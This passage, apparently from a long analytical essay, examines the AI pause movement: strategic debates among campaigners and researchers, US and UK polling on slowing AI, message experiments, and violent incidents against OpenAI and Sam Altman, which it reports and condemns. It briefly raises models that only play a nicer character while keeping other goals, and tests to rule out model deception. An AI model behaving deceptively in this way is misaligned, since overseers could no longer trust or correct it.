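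Elmore admitted that a pause could end in a sudden jump in AI's abilities. She was thinking of better training methods, which are harder to regulate than better chips, the usual worry about a compute overhang. She thought regulators could reduce this danger by raising the limit on computing power in small, scheduled steps.

### Belrose's reply

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. She reasoned that engineers make complicated systems safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and that a pause would restrict alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought the field's history supported her. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had worked mostly on theory and made little progress. Since then, training models on people's ratings of their answers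 had turned systems that were hard to control into helpful assistants.

One commenter objected that the failure of the old research does not show that the new research works. Training on ratings may only teach a model to play a nicer character, without changing the goals it would pursue if it had more power. Later models can help settle this. Belrose's case for continuing gets stronger if safety methods developed on one generation of models keep working on the next, while the case for stopping gets stronger if each generation fails in ways that earlier tests missed.

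Belrose also expected that some countries would stay out of any realistic pause, and that the least careful researchers would move to those countries or work for them remotely. Manheim called this a straw man. He wanted governments to start by monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws, and then negotiate international limits that would still allow any system that developers had shown to be safe. Belrose replied that she had understood this plan but did not believe enough countries would sign.

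She opposed even a pause that every country joined. She put the chance of permanent tyranny at 30–40% if efforts to enforce such a pause succeeded, and the existential risk from failed alignment at 1–2%. On those figures, a pause that removed all the risk from misalignment would prevent at most two percentage points of risk and add at least 30. Someone who put the risk from misalignment at 50% and the risk of tyranny at 5% could use the same arithmetic to support any pause that removed more than a tenth of the misalignment risk.

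Critics disputed Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny. One said it meant little until Belrose specified how the pause would work, since a world body with military powers is very different from a treaty with inspections. Manheim pointed out that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. Belrose agreed that an ordinary treaty was possible but thought a pause would very likely need something stronger. More estimates won't resolve this, but a detailed draft treaty like the one MIRI has since written might, because arms-control experts could judge how much power it would give the inspectors.

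### Company policies as a route to a pause

The month after the debate, Evan Hubinger proposed another way to get a pause. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, had helped draft the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that campaigners should demand such policies from every company and government.

His plan starts much as Anthropic's did, with companies making conditional promises to stop and governments turning them into law. Before any model could take over, regulators start requiring developers to show that they understand their models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception. A company that can't do this has to stop, and moves its researchers from building larger models to understanding the ones it has.

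Hubinger thought companies would agree to this more readily than to an immediate pause, because it asks them to give up possible future profits rather than current ones. Governments also find it easier to make a few reckless companies comply once most of the industry has signed up. He found the word "pause" too vague. Anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to adopt that condition.

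He still wanted campaigners to continue, because he thought pause advocacy had built useful public support, without which company policies might fail. Someone could also favour company policies and want a halt as drastic as any campaigner's. *We're not ready*, another post about responsible scaling, describes an ideal pause that would cover larger models, advanced chips and important new algorithms, and might last for decades, with small steps forward in between.

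Anthony Aguirre, who had organized the open letter, replied that a company deciding for itself when to resume faces the same competition that made it race, and he wanted outside authorities to decide instead. Another critic doubted the tests because people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, such as having it reason step by step. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated how reliable the tests could be.

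Events have so far supported Aguirre. Several governments now require companies to publish safety plans, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and one executive cited competition as a reason. Hubinger's route would look much better if a frontier company stopped training a more powerful model because of its own policy while its competitors kept going.

### Access

A commenter on Elmore's essay asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed the one-sentence statement on extinction if pause protests had begun six months earlier. The commenter saw promising signs in Congress and at the European Commission in 2023 and feared that protesters would turn a fairly cooperative discussion hostile.

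Elmore's essay had already argued that such fears made more sense when hardly anyone had heard of AI risk and people might have judged the whole field by one activist. She argued that each group matters less as more people form their own opinions. She also thought radicals could help moderates by making them look reasonable, which is one side of what researchers call the radical flank effect. Another commenter argued that campaigners can put pressure on companies from outside and still be considerate, as Martin Luther King was. Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first, but she ruled out only violence, not hostility.

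Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that radicals help moderates only if people can tell the two apart. He expects opponents to blame research groups for whatever protesters do, because both often depend on the same donors.

The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted his wording.

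Lost access is hard to measure because nobody announces a decision not to invite someone. The British government's institute still tests frontier models after more than three years of protests, which is evidence against the broadest version of the fear that protest leads to lost access. Defenders of protest would have reason to reconsider if several evaluators or advisers could name a company or ministry that stopped talking to them because of it, as would doubters if the companies under the most public pressure gave outside testers more access than the others did.

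### Slogans and policy

Rob Miles, who explains alignment on YouTube, attended a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023 with a sign that read only "Careful Now". In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), he said he chose those words partly because he was not sure what else he fully believed that would fit on a sign. He also said it felt almost dishonest to yell for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse.

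Elmore answered that people take away something broader than the slogan. They learn that AI is dangerous and that they can support a solution that does not involve building it. Lawmakers will write the details anyway, so campaigners only have to convey what a law should achieve.

Miles still worried that "Pause AI" could include narrow systems that save lives. He thought most AI was good for people and wanted special treatment only for systems with general, superhuman abilities. He also warned against adding other complaints, since opponents could answer the weakest one and appear to win. By the end of the conversation, he was convinced that pausing was better than not pausing, but not that campaigning for a pause would improve the world. By contrast, one organizer of the October 2023 protests had told Elmore that he was surer about the campaign than about the pause.

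Leicht expects simple demands to become outdated. If a movement had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level or a fixed limit on computing power, its demand would be unworkable now. Experts can change their proposals quickly, but supporters who have marched for one may see a change as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no similar count to show whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

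This is a good reason to keep numbers out of protest slogans. It is a weaker objection to demanding a halt until AI is safe, because that demand doesn't go out of date when a new model comes out. PauseAI UK has also given MPs a detailed amendment on reporting cyberattacks, so the same group can have both a simple slogan and a technical proposal. Leicht's worry will have proved correct if lawmakers keep responding to calls for a pause with rules that do nothing about the most powerful models.

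### Polarization

Elmore considered polarization the biggest danger of campaigning. She imagined Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to "Pause AI". Overnight, his opponents would dislike the idea, and anyone who wanted to regulate AI would seem to be on his side. She did not think advocates could do much to prevent something like this, and expected AI to become a political issue whether they campaigned or not. Her partial remedy was a coalition too varied to be identified with one party.

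A commenter thought Elmore had passed over the problem of polarization too quickly. The commenter argued that polarization comes in degrees, and that some kinds leave politicians more able to negotiate sensibly than others. Even if some polarization is inevitable, campaigners could still make it worse.

Both sides worry about the example of climate change. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that the issue had become polarized in the United States and that AI campaigners had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs". *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran campaigner on inequality and emissions, calls a split between left and right almost inevitable. The writer sees the public and experts opposing companies and governments, as they do on climate, and suggests ways to interest conservatives but refuses to pretend to be one.

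*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* advises advocates to keep quiet about immigration, housing and the Middle East, because their opinions on these would only hurt their credibility with people who might otherwise agree about AI. It says they can't avoid the politics of computing power, licensing and treaties, because they want governments to act on these.

The timing and location of a partisan split would help show who is responsible for it. If the gap between the parties widens after large protests, and mostly in the places that had them, campaigners are probably contributing. If it opens when a president takes a side, even in places that have had no protests, restraint by campaigners would have done little to prevent it. Pollsters could also show voters the same proposal, adding a protest group's name for a randomly chosen subset, and compare the gap between the parties with and without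 the name.

### Who reasons better

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought it bizarre that rationalists had worried so much about how politics affects people's judgment and then gave it so little thought when they took up activism. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he compared "radicals", who seek costly restrictions on AI, with "moderates" like himself, who try to persuade companies to take cheap precautions.

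Moderates spend their time with people who know how AI works and will notice a weak argument. They can admit doubts, and they often learn something from the people they are trying to persuade. Radicals mostly address politicians and voters who know little about AI and whose attention they first have to win, so a careless claim does them less harm. Shlegeris did not conclude that the moderates' strategy was right, and he thought that working inside an AI company, which he does not do, carried substantial risks of its own. One reply explained these risks by noting that the better people know and like someone, the harder they find it to see that person's work as harmful.

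Yudkowsky replied that moderates had made some of the worst mistakes. He cited work at Open Philanthropy that in 2021 put the median date for human-level AI at 2050, and a report that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. He thought people had settled on estimates that sounded reasonable to their friends. The 2050 forecast now looks far too late, though he misremembered a detail of the second report and accepted a correction. Others answered that people with extreme beliefs can still use moderate methods, and that mistakes often look obvious only afterwards.

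A PauseAI volunteer who used to work in machine learning didn't recognize Shlegeris's description of radicals. The volunteer said the group's campaign against Google DeepMind was about specific broken commitments, and that the organizers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer admitted that it was hard to have a real conversation with people at frontier companies.

In 2023, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, was more worried about the culture of the whole field. He hoped that AI safety would become the place where the brightest young researchers went to talk about the latest models. He feared that it would instead resemble the environmentalists who oppose nuclear power, and would reject useful alignment research because the work might make companies look safe. A former organizer of the Fridays for Future climate strikes replied that activists and scientists had supported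 each other, but agreed that opposing nuclear power had been foolish.

Each side can always find a bad mistake by someone on the other, so a scored record of predictions would be more informative than these examples. Activists and moderates could give probabilities for the same questions, such as whether a company will keep a particular promise, and someone neutral could score them later. A large, consistent gap in scores would show which group understood AI and the companies better, but not whose strategy was better.

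### Whether small protests grow

Elmore's view of whom to persuade has gained support. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) argues that most AI researchers, American officials and heavy users of social media have already made up their minds, while the general public has barely heard the argument. But the post also warns that small protests could do great harm, because people who first hear about extinction risk from a few strangers with placards may dismiss it as a fringe belief and become harder to persuade later.

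In the post's simple model, each person joins a protest only after seeing enough others do so. Suppose that in a group of 100, one person will protest alone, a second will join if one other has, a third if two others have, and so on. All 100 eventually join. But if the second person instead needs to see two others, the protest never grows beyond one. The same small protest can therefore grow into a movement or fail to spread, depending on how many people are almost ready to join. In early 2025 the post's writer thought there was no chance of such growth yet.

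One campaigner replied that small protests were the only way to get big ones, although attendance in San Francisco had stayed at around 25 to 40 people. Another commenter, who had joined protests against an American internet bill and a German railway station, remembered both being large almost from the start. A third pointed out that the station's opponents could draw on a long tradition of environmental protest in southern Germany.

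Events in London have since given both sides some support. PauseAI UK grew from two protesters in 2023 to about 1,000 in November 2026, so the early protests did not ruin the cause there. But the big march followed a burst of alarming news, which fits the post's advice to raise awareness first. An experiment could test the warning about first impressions by having some people first learn about the danger from film of a small protest and others from a scientist, then presenting the same argument to both groups.

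### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht published his essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He agrees that the public broadly supports regulating AI, but doubts that complicated arguments about losing control of it can hold a movement together. He thinks organizers would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and on dislike of technology companies. These concerns have more political appeal, so he expects them to take over the movement, especially as the 2028 presidential election approaches.

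Leicht also thinks organizers could spoil the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI, after opposition from figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Leicht thinks the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine. A few thousand activists matter to politicians mainly as a sign of what many more voters think. If AI safety donors had paid to recruit those activists, the proposal's supporters could have called them "astroturf" (fake grassroots) and also dismissed the voters who had objected unprompted. Senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where the field's money went.

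Leicht considers expert credibility the field's other main asset and thinks visible protests could damage it more than Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall did, because protests attract more coverage. That seems doubtful, since the collapse of FTX was front-page news around the world and most people have never heard of a pause protest.

He would prefer separate groups that each speak for particular people. His example is Encode, which used its standing as a youth group to promote legislation against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could represent workers or artists. If none of them used the AI safety label, a mistake by one would do less damage to the rest. However, separate groups don't solve the astroturf problem if the same donors pay for them. Encode has taken money from AI safety funders.

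### Allies

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He calls reluctance like Leicht's a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the result.

The industry has a real financial advantage in elections. By spring 2026, Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI investors and executives, claimed to have raised $140 million. Much of AI safety's money can't be used to counter this because it is held by charities, which are not allowed to support candidates.

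Sherman, whose main concern is still extinction, wants to reach people by "side roads". Transformer illustrates the idea with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at work, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. A teenager is using ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and an older child wants to leave college and work in construction. They could all want more control over AI companies without caring about superintelligence.

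Some of these worries lead toward the field's own. Losing a job to AI, for example, is a small version of gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over so much to AI that they can no longer steer society. Data centres' water use is a different kind of worry, because rules about water would do nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer he thought the two sides would struggle to agree on that issue. He feared that passionate allies who understood AI poorly would overwhelm the people who understood it better.

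Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks climate groups can use very different tactics and still form one movement because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Screenwriters who strike over AI, residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence have no such goal in common. She suggested they could meet regularly to look for one. Irreplaceable is trying to offer a common goal by demanding a freeze, though its October walkout drew only about two dozen people to OpenAI's office.

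*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes concern about the concentration of wealth and power as common ground. It urges campaigners to go to unions, churches and town halls, and to movements such as No Kings. This could bring in far more people than leafleting has. But No Kings exists to oppose President Trump, so joining it could hasten the split along party lines that campaigners want to avoid.

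Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme that trains online video makers to explain AI safety, complains that people in the field rarely try anything without concrete proof that it will work. Nobody has yet made the field much more diverse, so there are no figures on whether greater diversity would help pass laws.

Leicht and McCoy both want workers and other affected groups to take part, but they disagree mainly about whether those groups should form one movement. In a looser alliance, separate organizations could support the same bill for their own reasons without agreeing about anything else. The opposition to the 2025 proposal worked roughly like this, though its members only had to agree to oppose it. To pass a law, they would also have to agree on its contents.

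The fate of future bills could show whether Leicht or McCoy is right. Leicht is right about capture if broad coalitions win protections for children and workers while lawmakers keep dropping the sections on the most capable models. McCoy is right about power if those sections fail when only AI safety groups support them, but pass once unions or parents' groups join in. As for astroturfing, researchers could ask congressional staff whether they take constituents' calls less seriously after learning who paid for the campaign.

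## Effects on public opinion, including the effects of disruption and violence

Leicht and the campaigners he criticizes agree that most people already want governments to regulate AI, and opinion polls support them. The earliest of these polls date from spring 2023, before the pause groups had done much campaigning. Comparing those early polls with polls from late 2026 gives some idea of whether three years of letters, marches and hunger strikes changed people's minds.

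### Support for slowing AI since 2023

In the week after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, repeated the poll and got 51%. That August, 58% of Americans still supported a six-month pause. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, also worked with YouGov that month and reported that 82% wanted to develop AI slowly and deliberately, and that 76% worried about extinction.

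Three polls in September 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave them four options for what AI companies should do. 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. It found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized the third poll in its headline, which said that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

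| Date | Pollster (all US adults) | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | YouGov | Support a pause on AI research? | 58–61% yes |
| Spring 2023 | Rethink Priorities | The same | 51% yes |
| August 2023 | AI Policy Institute and YouGov | Go slowly and deliberately? | 82% yes |
| August 2023 | AI Policy Institute and YouGov | Worried about extinction? | 76% yes |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
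| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four speeds? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, reported by Labow (2,140 people) | Too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast |

The drop in support for a halt from 58% to 30% may reflect a change in the answer options rather than in opinion. In 2023 respondents could only say yes or no to a pause, while in 2026 they could choose a slowdown instead. The two cautious answers from 2026 add up to 77%, close to the 82% of August 2023. Concern about human survival also seems little changed. The questions differ too much to rule out a change of several points either way, but there is no sign of a big shift.

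Campaigners can't take credit for creating the majority, because it existed before PauseAI's first public protest in May 2023. The open letter may have raised the first figures a little, but it is unlikely to have persuaded half the country within a week. It also gave pollsters a specific policy to ask about.

Support for regulation may have grown. In biennial public surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in the next survey, according to Transformer. In the United States, Gallup found in October 2025 that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Eleven months later, a Quinnipiac poll found that 86% thought companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

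Campaigns are only one possible reason. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention the company leaders' own calls for a slowdown and the prominence of data centres in that autumn's elections. Even such news may change general attitudes less than it seems to. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, about the same as in March, although tens of thousands of people had just signed up with PauseAI. That month's alarming news seems mainly to have mobilized people who already disliked where AI was heading.

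### How much people care

People can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without worrying about it much. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but 72% said they worried about AI little or not at all in everyday life, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Wilson argued in *Effective AI Outreach* that at least 22% should have been very worried. The long time horizon may explain some of the gap, since only 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years. That is close to the share who worried a lot, though they may not have been the same people.

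Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked whether AI would lead to human extinction, 17% of respondents called it very likely and 27% somewhat likely. The combined 44% is twice the share that Rethink Priorities found when its question set a 50-year limit.

Few people name AI as an extinction risk unless asked about it directly. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. It estimated that 58% would mention climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 9% AI, about the same as natural disasters. Quinnipiac's 73% is for Americans polled two years later, so the comparison is loose, but much of the difference probably comes from naming the danger in the question. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more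 concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

Views on AI appear to be starting to affect votes. *UK Compass* (2026), based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports that the public overwhelmingly wants more active regulation and that people's views on AI increasingly shape how they vote. American voters who feel this way have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

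People act more readily on things near their homes. Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre, and the developers did not get to build it. Six times as many people signed that petition as were at PauseAI's February march in London at its peak. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, but the petitioners also had a local target they could defeat.

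### Democrats and Republicans

AI had not split Americans along party lines by September 2026, though more Democrats than Republicans thought it was developing too fast (76% to 54% in the AP-NORC poll). Elmore had worried in 2023 that Donald Trump would embrace a pause and turn his opponents against it. Trump instead opposed slowing AI, citing competition with China, but most Republicans still thought it was developing too fast. Two-thirds of all adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

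One poll can't show whether the 22-point gap is growing or whether campaigners affected it, but it does offer some guidance on which issues they should raise. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The parties differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. A campaign that also objects to data centres' carbon emissions may therefore gain marchers on the left but lose some sympathy on the right.

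### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from everything else in the news, which polls can't do. Critics in AI ethics have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in the first half of 2024. Of the 10,800 people recruited, 9,300 were in the United States and the rest were in Britain.

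Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, another's described present harms such as bias, and the third's praised AI's abilities. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone as similar as possible across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

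The catastrophic headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

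Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that reading about AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the second, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. That effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. If warnings about extinction do crowd out other concerns, the effect is too small or too unreliable to detect in samples of several thousand.

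The results are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a movement around the risk of extinction. Even after reading the catastrophic headlines, people considered present harms more likely. They also thought a catastrophe would have roughly as much impact as those harms, which may mean that many of them were not imagining the death of everyone they knew. But five headlines are little exposure compared with a campaign that repeats its warnings for years, and a friend who has joined a protest is probably more persuasive than a headline.

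### Which harms make people act?

Social Change Lab set out to test action as well as opinion. It originally proposed experiments in Britain and the United States with about 1,600 participants and eight versions of the message. Its British trial in March 2026 was larger, with 3,467 adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to do something about those harms.

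Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and extinction, in last place, 14. The scores are relative, so they don't mean that only 14% of people would act on extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though still a small effort.

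Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They recommended leading with everyday harms to work, relationships and mental health, which they think reach the public better than warnings about catastrophe. They think the public matters because politicians in democracies respond to it.

Both pieces of research concern the average person, who may be the wrong person to study for some campaigns. The 10,000 dedicated volunteers Miller wants would be roughly one in 5,400 of Britain's 54 million adults, and a trial of 3,467 people would on average include fewer than one of them. A message that appeals to almost no one could still be the best way to find those volunteers. This may help explain why London's pause march in November was at least as large as the broader march two weeks later. But a group that wants a million people in the street,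 or wants ordinary voters to punish a politician, should take the trial seriously.

The British ranking may also not hold in the United States, given how far the parties there disagree about the environment.

### Disruption and the radical flank

These experiments used written messages, so they provide little evidence about what happens when activists block a door or a road. Research on other movements suggests that a movement's most confrontational members, its radical flank, can help the moderates by getting the subject into the news. People who share the worry but dislike the disruption then look for a more reasonable group to support, and officials can show they are responding by meeting that group. But the radicals can also damage the moderates' reputation when the public confuses the two, as Leicht warned.

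Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can help or hurt a movement, and that violence can bring down a whole movement. Her example of a helpful flank is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group later declared that its direct action had failed. But based on its research, Social Change Lab credits the roadblocks with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. More moderate groups then gained ground, and real policy changes followed.

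Heating bills in Britain also rose sharply in late 2021 and 2022, which would have drawn attention to insulation even without the roadblocks. This makes it hard to know how much of the later change the protesters caused.

The case also differs from AI in ways that make it a doubtful guide. Few people were talking about insulation before the roadblocks, while AI is in the news every day, so blocking an office door adds much less attention. The moderate groups also had an affordable, familiar policy to offer, which Britain could adopt without other countries' agreement. Some moderate AI proposals, such as independent testing, are similar, but a worldwide pause is not, partly because it would need China's agreement. A radical flank might therefore help people who want safety tests more than it helps PauseAI.

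Miller finds the example of the British abolitionists encouraging. They combined lobbying in Parliament with a popular campaign, and he thinks they changed public opinion very quickly. But the law against the slave trade came 20 years after they founded their committee in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that an activist had threatened its staff. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, the group that had been blocking the company's doors.

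Stop AI publicly named one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, in a statement. Its members had found his West Oakland home unlocked that morning and did not know where he was. They feared he might be a danger to himself or others and alerted security teams at the major American companies trying to build superintelligence, though they said they knew of no specific threat. In the same statement, they told Kirchner that they cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not done anything he couldn't come back from.

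PauseAI US condemned any threat of violence and noted that its volunteers must sign an agreement to stay non-violent and obey the law. Transformer reported a few days later that details were still emerging. The lockdown and Stop AI's alarm are well established, but it is unclear who threatened whom and in what words.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

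According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), officers found kerosene, a lighter, incendiary devices and a document called "Your Last Warning". The document allegedly called for the killing of AI executives and investors, gave names and addresses, and asked others to join in. It also discussed humanity's "impending extinction", according to *If I am going to advocate for others to kill* (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

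California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard and with attempted arson. He also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer called the attack a property crime, according to The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026). Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and may have helped him. In July his lawyer said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

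Within two days of the attack, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) denies this and condemns the attack. He had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence, though someone had flagged one as ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that in December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". A volunteer could have written the same words about phoning a senator, so it is hard to blame moderators for not seeing them as a warning.

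Elmore was traveling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she faced questions about a man who had attacked Altman's home, even though the Discord server belonged to PauseAI and she runs the separate PauseAI US. This kind of confusion makes a radical flank harmful. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack the day it happened in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

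Many people outside the field reacted differently. Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about the attack and asking how to contribute to the suspect's bail, some under their full names. Similar comments had followed the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. People who post such comments are not a fair sample of the public, but their comments suggest that some of the sympathy for the attacker came from dislike of rich executives and had little to do with concern about extinction.

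The attack did not produce a lasting swing in favour of AI. Quinnipiac polled in March and September, before and after the attack, and expectations of harm from AI hardly changed. However, a short-lived effect could have faded by September, or that month's alarming news could have cancelled it out. Quinnipiac also asked about AI, not about the people campaigning against it, so the attack may have made voters or congressional staff warier of protesters without making anyone fonder of AI.

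### Does talk of extinction radicalize people?

The claim that superintelligence will kill everyone can easily be used to justify violence, since hurting a few executives can look like a lesser evil than letting them cause eight billion deaths. Yudkowsky and other prominent campaigners reject this conclusion, but they can't control who hears the claim. The headline of The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) makes this connection. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

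Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI as a threat to humanity. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Even if activists had kept quiet, an isolated and frightened young man could still have learned about the danger from the people building AI.

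If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, the case is also weaker evidence of how warnings affect most people, because a psychotic person may base a delusion on whatever is in the news. The warnings would still not be harmless, since they would have helped determine the target.

A reporter for Transformer noted that attacks on oil executives have not become common, even though activists have told the public for decades that climate change threatens civilization. The reporter argued that political organizing gives angry people something better to do than commit violence, and that the AI safety field had warned people of extinction before building a movement they could join.

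The two incidents give this argument some support. Moreno-Gama had been on PauseAI's server for two years, so access to a group was not enough to stop him. But PauseAI says he had no other involvement with it, which means he had no training, had not signed a promise of non-violence and perhaps had no fellow volunteers who knew him well. Kirchner belonged to a small group that practised civil disobedience, and his colleagues there noticed he was missing and warned the companies.

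That suggests a practical difference between gathering an audience and organizing people. A group like PauseAI, whose sign-ups far outnumber its reliable volunteers, has mostly an audience. It can't personally know many of the people who signed up, and it has frightened some of them without yet giving them anything to do.

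## Effects on laws, elections and companies

Public opinion helps campaigners only if it changes what lawmakers and companies do. By late 2026, campaigners could point to several state laws, an election in which AI was prominent, and chief executives asking for a slowdown, but it was harder to show that campaigning had caused any of these.

### How to judge a campaign's effect

A campaign caused a law if the law would not have passed without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign, so people have to guess. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing on its own, and a campaign raises this to 60%. If the bill passes, the chance that the campaign made the difference is (60 − 40) ÷ 60, or one in three. The campaign did well, but the bill would probably have passed anyway. The same campaign would still fail four times out of ten, and might then look useless.

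Shares of credit don't have to add up to 100%. If defeating a bill took both a legal analysis and a phone call from a famous ally, the lawyers and the ally can each truthfully say that the bill would have passed without them. If the analysis or the call would have been enough by itself, neither the lawyers nor the ally can say that, because the bill would have failed anyway.

It also matters who did the work, because only protest by a crowd outside Parliament counts as public mobilization, although a lobbyist with a draft bill or a company with $40 million can also advance AI safety.

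### California and New York

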